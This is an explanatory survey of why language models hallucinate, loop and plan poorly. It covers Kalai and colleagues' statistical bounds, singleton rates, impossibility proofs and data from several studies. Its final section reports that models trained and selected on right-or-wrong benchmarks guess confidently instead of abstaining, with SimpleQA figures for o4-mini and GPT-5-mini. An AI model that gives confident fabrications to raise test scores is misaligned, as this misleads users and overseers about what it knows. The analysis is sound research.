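# Hallucination, repetition and limited planning in language models: explanations from architecture, training and data

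## What are the three failures, and what kinds of explanation are on offer?

Large language models, which run chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. Their output is usually fluent, but researchers have extensively studied three characteristic failures. Models state falsehoods with confidence, sometimes repeat the same text endlessly, and often commit to a word before anything in the network has determined how the sentence will continue. Researchers disagree about the causes. Some attribute the failures to the network's design, others to the way developers train and grade it, the text it learns from, or the procedure that turns its probabilities into words.

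### The three failures

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define as a confident, plausible falsehood. This definition excludes garbled strings, which are not plausible, and hedged guesses, which are not confident. "I don't know" is an abstention, and counts as neither right nor false. Other definitions are looser. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page for general readers, defines hallucinations as plausible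 but false statements, whether or not they are confident. Hallucination rates from different sources therefore do not always measure the same thing.

The term "hallucination" also covers contradictions of the text in front of the model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the evidence is in the question. Such errors are called intrinsic hallucinations, or failures of faithfulness, while a wrong birthday is an extrinsic hallucination, or a failure of factuality. An answer can be faithful but untrue, as when a model repeats a false date from a document it was given.

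*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains a good example of repetition. Pipis and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a competition problem about pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The model counted the pairings correctly, then derived several times that each word is a sorted pair, and finally wrote "the word is the pair sorted" over and over without stopping. The paper counts a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. This measure catches verbatim loops but can miss the repeated reasoning that comes before them, when the wording still varies.

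Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found the same order of events in a model's internal representations. They sorted the representations of the sentences it wrote into 200 clusters, and found that the sequence began to cycle through the same few clusters while the wording of the sentences still differed. They also found loops of statements mainly in reasoning models, but loops of digits, such as those that appear in long division, in models of every type.

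The third failure, limited planning, is easiest to see in grammar. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, had models from the Qwen-3 family continue texts of the form "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". The verb has to agree with a number that comes after it. The smallest models chose "are" every time and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number whichever verb the experimenters supplied, but the number had no influence on their choice of verb. Larger models chose the correct verb on their own, but when the experimenters forced the wrong verb on them, they often changed the number to match it. The wrong verb then led to a false answer, so the third failure can cause the first.

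Planning needs a definition because many models now write out their plans. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, while latent planning happens inside the network and does not appear in the text. Hanna and Ameisen count something as latent planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word to appear and shapes the words leading up to it. They give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as a counterexample. A model may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and that representation may cause "Austin" to appear, but it does not cause the "is", which would have come anyway. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar but more formal definition, in which an internal feature must point to a future token and steering against that feature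 must alter tokens leading up to that token.

### How a model produces text

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most developers split text into tokens with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, and the fragments need not match syllables or units of meaning. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) links this to models' errors in counting letters, because a model that receives a word as two or three fragments never receives its spelling directly.

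The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the dominant design, attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, weighted by learned relevance. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. A state-space model, the main rival design, replaces attention with a compressed running state that it carries forward. In both designs, the last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores to probabilities.

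Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$:

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Next-token prediction means choosing $\theta$ to make real text probable, or equivalently to make this loss small:

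$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.01, it adds 4.6. The loss therefore rises steeply when the model gave the actual token a low probability, and minimizing it pushes the model towards calibration, meaning that events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The loss doesn't measure truth, so learning a false sentence in the corpus lowers it just as learning a true one does.

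During training, $x_{<t}$ always comes from the real text, even where the model would have written something else. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training efficient because the network can work on all positions of a document at once, but the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it generates text, it has only its own earlier output to continue from. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias.

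A decoding rule turns probabilities into words. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a temperature $T$. A token with score $z_i$ then has probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $T = 1$, they have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another opening word has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first word and produces a sentence with probability 0.30, although the second word would have led to one with probability 0.36.

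Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then change its behaviour in post-training, using worked examples, human or automated preferences between answers, or rewards for correct results. The claim that the loss has no term for truth is strictly true only of pretraining, because a reward for correct answers does depend on truth, at least for questions whose answers someone can check.

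### Five candidate causes

Architecture is the structure of the network, including how it combines information across positions and how much computation it can do before each token. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) makes the usual criticism of attention, that it retrieves whatever the context makes easy to associate and has no step that checks whether the association holds in this case.

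The training objective consists of the loss and teacher forcing. Wyatt and colleagues mainly blame this objective, and describe error accumulation, short-sighted word choice and poor planning as consequences of next-token prediction. Those who agree will want to change what the model predicts, for instance by training it to predict several future tokens at once (multi-token prediction).

Post-training and grading offer a separate possible explanation, because they determine which behaviors a model keeps. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who choose models by these scores end up favoring models that guess.

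Explanations from data concern what the training corpus contains and how often. A birthday that appears only once gives the model no pattern to learn from, and according to the statistical account of hallucination, such facts lead to errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Decoding is the last candidate explanation, because the same network can loop under one decoding rule but not another, and ordinary decoding never revises a token once it is chosen.

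Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, instead sort causes by stage into data, training and inference (running the finished model), with no separate category for architecture. They acknowledge that the stages overlap. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was given incomplete clinical notes and wrote fluent prescriptions with no basis. They offer gaps in the data, mismatched training, and inference heuristics as possible reasons, but sorting causes by stage does not establish which was responsible.

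### Whose property is left-to-right generation?

Some of the disagreement is about labels. Wyatt and colleagues list Mamba, a state-space model, among the alternatives to next-token prediction. Sadi and colleagues treat it as a change in architecture that keeps the same objective and decoding. Their classification is more accurate, since the Mamba models they test learned by next-token prediction, like any transformer. The confusion is understandable because researchers use "autoregressive", which means generating each token from the ones before, to describe the network, the loss and the decoding procedure.

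It is possible to pull these apart. The product formula above works for the tokens of a text in any order, not only from left to right. Masked diffusion models exploit this by learning to fill in blanked-out tokens in arbitrary order, but they normally also use a different kind of attention, in which every position can draw on every other, so that a plain comparison with a GPT-style model changes two things at once. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, removed the second difference. They trained a GPT-style network, in which each position draws only on tokens already revealed, with the loss

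$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{\sigma_i} \mid x_{\sigma_{<i}})\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is an ordering of the $n$ positions. Fix $\sigma$ to the ordinary reading order and this is standard next-token training. Draw it at random and it is equivalent to the masked diffusion objective. The network has to receive the position it is to fill as an extra input, but otherwise the order is a matter for the objective. On the same web text and at the same size, the random-order version learned markedly more slowly at first.

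Left-to-right generation seems to have some basis in language itself. In *OrderGPT*, Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026) scrambled the position labels so that the network had no information about reading order, then trained it on random orders. They derived an order from its attention patterns by placing positions that attended strongly to each other side by side. On encyclopedia passages of 80 tokens, the result was almost exactly left to right, with a rank correlation of 0.999 (1 is a perfect match). The method is designed in a way that favours keeping neighbours together, so the result is mostly evidence that nearby words predict each other best. Still, it makes reading order look less like an arbitrary choice by engineers.

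Kalai and colleagues go further and deny that producing one word at a time explains hallucination at all. Any probability distribution over whole texts implies a probability for each next word, so a system that composed complete documents in one go could be rewritten as a next-word predictor with the same errors. They note that this argument ignores computation. That matters little for falsehoods about birthdays, since no amount of computing recovers a date that was never in the data. But computation is central to planning, because a model can write "is" before "1" only if the network has already worked out the 1.

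### What an explanation has to predict

Sadi and colleagues point out that the claim "every data-induced error passes through a component" cannot be proved wrong, because every output passes through every component. The opposite claim, that it all comes from the data, has the same problem, because every trained network got its parameters from data. To be testable, an explanation must predict what will change when one factor changes and the others stay fixed, and preferably what will not.

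Their test of attention replaces it with a state-space mechanism while keeping the training text, the tokenizer and the approximate size the same. If attention is responsible for errors picked up from the supplied text, the number of those errors should change, while failures to recall a fact unaided should stay roughly as common. The prediction fails if neither changes or if both change together. The same comparison can test the statistical account of hallucination. That account does not rely on attention or transformers, so it gives no reason to expect unlearnable facts to become learnable after the swap.

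Evidence that one factor contributes to a failure doesn't rule out another. Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced looping in every open reasoning model they tested, with the network unchanged, so decoding matters. They also found that smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family at the same low temperature, so something about the model matters too. A loop can therefore depend on both and may have no single cause, much as the area of a field depends on both its length and its width.

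Clean comparisons are scarce. Even the matched pairs in Sadi and colleagues' experiment differ in some training settings and in parts of the network other than attention, so strictly speaking the experiment compares one architecture family with another.

The same standard applies inside a network, where experimenters can alter a single internal representation and leave the rest unchanged. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes evidence that information is present from evidence that the model uses it, and there can be strong evidence of the first with little of the second. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. A small classifier could often predict the animal from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of that sentence. But when they replaced that state with one from a prompt that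 had led to a different animal, the model wrote that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

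## Why would a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

Web text contains errors, and a model trained to imitate it will reproduce some of them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that certain falsehoods would remain even if every sentence in the training data were true. They show that if a calibrated model is bad at telling valid statements from invalid ones, it must also write invalid ones.

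### From writing statements to recognizing them

A finite set $\mathcal{X}$ of plausible texts splits into valid texts, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that never produces an error, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$. The trained model is another distribution over the same texts, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, $\mathrm{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$.

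Now set a quiz, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items follow the training distribution and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, each equally likely to come up. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to accept a text as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and to reject it otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of quiz items on which this rule gives the wrong verdict. Theorem 1 is then

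$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts that the rule accepts. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, is a measure of miscalibration. If the model produces texts from the accepted set 70% of the time, while only 60% of real text belongs to that set, $\delta$ is 0.1.

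The proof splits the rule's mistakes into accepted errors and rejected valid texts. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the quiz, but the rule accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, twice that share. Wrongly accepted errors therefore add at least double their quiz share to the model's error rate.

For valid texts that the rule wrongly rejects, let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of texts it rejects. Valid texts in $\mathcal{B}$ make up $p(\mathcal{B})/2$ of the quiz. The model generates texts from $\mathcal{B}$ with probability $p(\mathcal{B})$, to within $\delta$. Valid texts can account for little of that probability, because the model assigns each of them at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and all of them together at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

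The bound can be very close to the model's real error rate. Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the quiz, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half. The accepted set is empty, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$ and the real error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

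### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The theorem has force only if $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this after pretraining. Multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{T}$ by a factor $s$, then rescale so that the total is 1 again. The expected pretraining loss changes to

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(\mathcal{T})\log s + \log\big(1 - \hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) + s\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})\big)$$

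The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$, which equals $\delta$ up to sign. If $\delta$ is not zero, some small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. This assumes that the network can approximate such a rescaling, which is a modest assumption for a large model because the rescaling has only one adjustable number.

A small $\delta$ is also easy to achieve. A model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would have one. $\delta$ covers only one confidence threshold, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate it by comparing the share of training texts with the share of generated texts whose probability exceeds that threshold.

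The best-known evidence that pretrained models are calibrated comes from OpenAI's plots for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprint the plots but distinguish calibration over freely generated statements from calibration on multiple-choice tests and calibration over single words. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but rarely state plausible falsehoods because they mostly produce gibberish. The evidence for the kind of calibration the theorem needs is therefore partly indirect, and the case for it depends more on the argument from the loss.

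### Counting what the corpus leaves out

To get a number from the theorem, we need to know how many facts the corpus is missing. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the corpus, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of samples that appear exactly once. This works because a sample picked at random from a collection of $N$ is new relative to the others exactly when it appears only once. The fraction of such samples is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next sample will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass.

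Kalai and colleagues apply this to question-and-answer pairs. In their model each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random and independently of all the others, so that knowing a thousand birthdays is no help with the next one. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by $N$, the number of training examples. Theorem 3 states that with probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm whatever ends up with

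$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the answer and the abstention, and the term in $N$ allows for chance variation in the sample.

The proof in the Kalai and colleagues supplement relies mainly on changing the order of events. If a question's answer is not in the training data, the trained model cannot depend on it, so the proof can treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever the model's verdicts are, it will then get half of that question's share of the quiz wrong on average. Summing over all such questions gives a misclassification rate of about half the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

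Suppose that 20% of the training examples are singletons, each question has 364 wrong dates, and calibration is perfect. The term for wrong answers then subtracts about half a percentage point. The rest depends on the size of the sample:

| Training examples | Subtracted for sample size | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (the formula gives −71%) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
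| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

With 10,000 examples, any hallucination rate is consistent with the theorem. With 100 million, the theorem's lower bound is close to the paper's shorthand that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations.

The bound cannot be raised much. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorizes every answer in the training data. For a question with no recorded answer, it abstains at the same rate as in the corpus and otherwise picks a date at random. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

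The same algorithm gets every singleton right, because it has memorized them all. Its errors concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus, and singletons matter only because their number indicates how many such people there are. Real networks may well get singletons wrong too, but Theorem 3 does not require this, contrary to a common misreading.

It also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model abstains on a given question as often as writers do, but writers abstain when they don't know the answer themselves, and the model lacks different knowledge than they do.

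This argument applies mainly to arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training data, such as people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of the ones it writes. Capitals of countries appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound does not imply that a model will get them wrong. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn from other examples. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason why a model should contradict a document it has been given, such as one it is summarizing, because the document is enough to check the claim.

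### Do models follow the bound?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets with different singleton rates ("monofact" is an older word for singleton). Kalai and colleagues cite the results as largely supporting the theory. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala were also the two named reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper, so the support is not entirely independent.

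Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained them on samples of 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase but not the slope of one half, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The exact coefficients varied a good deal between models and data sets, and Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide. The bigram design probably explains part of the effect, because such a model can splice two true records wherever they share an entry, and models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less.

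Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Fewer singletons again meant fewer falsehoods. In another experiment, they held the singleton rate fixed and changed the calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of the smallest T5 model. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that a model's hallucination rate can fall below the singleton rate only if the model gives up some calibration.

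The GPT-2 results fit less well. GPT-2 has the left-to-right design of today's chatbots, and in both GPT-2 models the late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8–10%. The bound doesn't explain why the designs differ or why timing matters. A lower hallucination rate is also not always an improvement, since a model that only repeated one true sentence would have an error rate of zero. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may keep returning to the facts its trainers repeated.

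### When the model represents the concept badly

Missing facts are only one way to fail the Is-It-Valid quiz. A model may also have all the data it needs and be unable to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues write $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ for the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given family can reach, whatever its parameters and threshold. For questions with exactly one valid answer among $C$ choices, and no option to abstain, they prove that

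$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

This bound has no calibration term, so miscalibration offers no way around it.

The paper's example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give each ending the same probability after either opening. Its best possible misclassification rate is one half, and with two choices the formula gives an error rate of at least one half. A longer context would fix the problem but more text of the same kind would not, which is the opposite of what happens with a missing birthday.

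Letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, a word it receives as fragments such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, writes the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and counts one D. Assuming the two models learned from similar data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that the poor representation of the word was the main cause of the error. If so, the error comes from the model rather than its training data, and a chain of thought can correct it, which it could not do for a birthday missing from that data.

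They also briefly mention two other sources of error. Some questions take too much computation to answer, such as what an encrypted message says. Others are unlike the training data. For example, a model may answer that a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers if such questions are rare in its training data.

### The awkward case of invented references

Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that earlier studies found fabrication rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how the experimenters prompted it. Kalai and Vempala conclude, however, that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, because few of them are singletons. Authors want attention for their work, so a paper's title appears on personal web pages, in publication indexes and in other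 papers' bibliographies.

This doesn't refute the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it does mean that something besides missing data contributes to the errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity. A network may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to encode everything else it learned. Kalai and colleagues describe the problem in terms of representation, and remark that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text.

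The evidence on frequency supports them. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's computer science references were more accurate for papers with more citations, and almost word-perfect for those with more than about 1,000. The experiment required a fixed data format that didn't allow the model to answer "I don't know", so it may have invented references more often than it would in ordinary use, but this affects the comparison between obscure and famous papers much less.

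A threshold near 1,000 citations is far from the theorem's distinction between facts that are in the corpus and facts that are not. Citation counts are only a proxy, because nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a reference occurs in GPT-4.1's training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same proxy for references, but it also cites earlier work that examined the pretraining corpus itself and found that accuracy on ordinary questions rose with the number of relevant documents. An ideal memorizer would need one document, so the gap between that ideal and the observed curve roughly measures how much a network fails to retain from text it has seen.

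The pattern of mistakes within a reference also fits this explanation. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* summarizes studies in which titles were the most accurate part of real references and DOIs, the serial codes that publishers assign, were the least accurate. A model can partly reconstruct a title from the paper's subject, but a DOI is more arbitrary, like a birthday. So references seem to involve both mechanisms that Kalai and colleagues describe, since the network stores repeated facts imperfectly and some details can't be predicted from the rest of the text.

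### False text in the training data

All of this assumes a corpus without errors, but real corpora contain many. Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that researchers most often attributed hallucination to inadequate training data. They cite, among others, a 2022 paper by Dziri and colleagues, which asked whether datasets or models were at fault, and the 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues that introduced TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Lin and colleagues called such answers "imitative falsehoods". The models in both papers are now several generations old, but Kalai and colleagues cite work as recent as 2025 in which models reproduced errors from their training text.

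Errors can come from either the dataset or the model. A birthday missing from the training data leads to errors even if nothing in that data is false, and the trigram model makes errors even when its training data is complete. False text is a third cause, which Kalai and colleagues don't analyze formally because the mathematics is obvious. If the training distribution contains falsehoods, a model that imitates it well will produce them too, and they expect the error rate to be higher than their bounds.

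Imitated falsehoods should behave differently from errors about rare facts. A misconception that appears thousands of times is easy to learn, so a model should repeat it more reliably the more often it appears and the better the model fits its data. Errors about a rare fact should instead become less common as the fact is repeated. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is plausible, because a large corpus usually contains the correction along with the myth, and post-training only has to make the model more likely to give the correction. Post-training can't help in this way when a fact was never recorded, because the corpus contains no correction.

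### Does "inevitable" follow?

The word "inevitable" comes mainly from a different kind of proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) say that a model hallucinates if its answer to any question differs from that of a "ground truth" function $f$, which gives the one correct answer to every possible question. They list all the models under consideration, in every state of training, as $\hat{h}_0, \hat{h}_1, \dots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, \dots$. They then define $f$ so that its answer to $s_i$ differs from the answer $\hat{h}_i$ gives, which makes every model on the list wrong about at least one question. If $f$'s answer to $s_i$ must differ from the answers of all the models up to and including $\hat{h}_i$, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

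This is a valid diagonal argument, but the order of its steps matters. It fixes the models first and then constructs a world that contradicts them. If the world is fixed first and its truths are computable, some program gets them all right. Xu and colleagues have ruled out a single model that is correct in every possible world, which is much more than anyone needs from a chatbot. Their conclusion applies more directly to problems that no program can solve, such as deciding in general whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, but few of the hallucinations that people complain about involve such problems.

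Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. A set of questions can be infinite and still rarely come up. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, but people hardly ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. They infer that failures in practice must come from the data or the algorithm, not from the diagonal argument.

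That seems right, though "enough" is a demanding condition, and the singleton rate measures how far a corpus is from meeting it. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the real world and are finite, as every corpus is. Suzuki and colleagues wrongly set it aside as a result about training data that differ in distribution from the real world.

Both arguments change if a model may abstain. Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model which answers any unseen question will be wrong in some possible world. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, extends the computability argument to systems that may decline to answer. Suppose a program always replies, says "yes" to every sentence that a formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every sentence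 that the theory can refute, and may abstain on the rest. The sentences to which it says "yes" would form a computable set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians have proved that no such set exists, so the program cannot exist. A program that always replies can therefore avoid errors only by abstaining on some sentences that the theory can prove or refute. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result, which gives no estimate of how often deployed models hallucinate.

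The statistical bound is easier to escape. In the missing-birthday example, the corpus might always state a date while the model always replies "I don't know". That reply is the only text the quiz rule accepts. The model produces it with probability 1 and the corpus with probability 0, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. The model's real error rate is also zero. Abstaining can avoid errors because it breaks calibration, but breaking calibration does not always avoid errors. A model that always answered "3 July" would also have a $\delta$ of 1, and if the date were wrong, it would be wrong every time.

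Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it places on statements that are not in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a calibrated model must innovate if its training data is missing anything, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most one in a thousand unseen statements is true, then with 95% probability, false statements account for at least 98% of a model's innovation rate. More training data does not remove the problem if the model still innovates.

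The result rests on the strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for sandwiches and birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out new truths from old ones. The accompanying experiment does little to show that the result holds without this assumption. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rates rose and fell together. However, their judges decided only whether each text could pass for a review, which depends more on coherence than on truth.

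A system can therefore avoid errors about arbitrary facts by answering only from what it has stored and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues describe such a system, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most of what people ask of a chatbot. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining and nothing more. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero, and that it has not done so because tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

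## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer. Gaps in the training data explain why a model may lack the correct answer, but these were finished products, which can answer "I don't know". Explanations for such frequent guessing focus on the tests that developers use and on what happens in post-training.

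### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. It has 1,000 questions, and a model can reliably answer 600 of them. On each of the other 400, the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If the model abstains on those 400, it gets 600 points (60%). If it guesses, it gets about 640 points (64%) and makes about 360 errors. A model that guesses therefore ranks above one that abstains, because the test scores an error the same as an abstention.

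Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining even when the odds are much worse than 10%. A blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, and an abstention scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. If the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is correct, at least one must have some chance of being correct, whatever the test-taker believes, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

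A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for errors, the threshold $t$ is zero, so any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Some school examinations already work this way. On a test with five options per question, deducting a quarter of a point for each error gives a threshold of 20%, so blind guessing gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option gains by guessing. Giving a credit of $t$ for abstaining and nothing for an error leads to the same choices, because adding a constant to every score and rescaling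 converts one scheme into the other.

Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks behind four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, a programming test, fails a model whether it submits a wrong fix or says it can't find one. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. But a model could get a perfect result on that measure by answering every question wrong and stating 0% confidence each time.

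### Two models with opposite habits

Accuracy alone can leave out a lot about how a model answers, as OpenAI's o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini illustrate. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first as written, and then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

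| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, questions as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, questions as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

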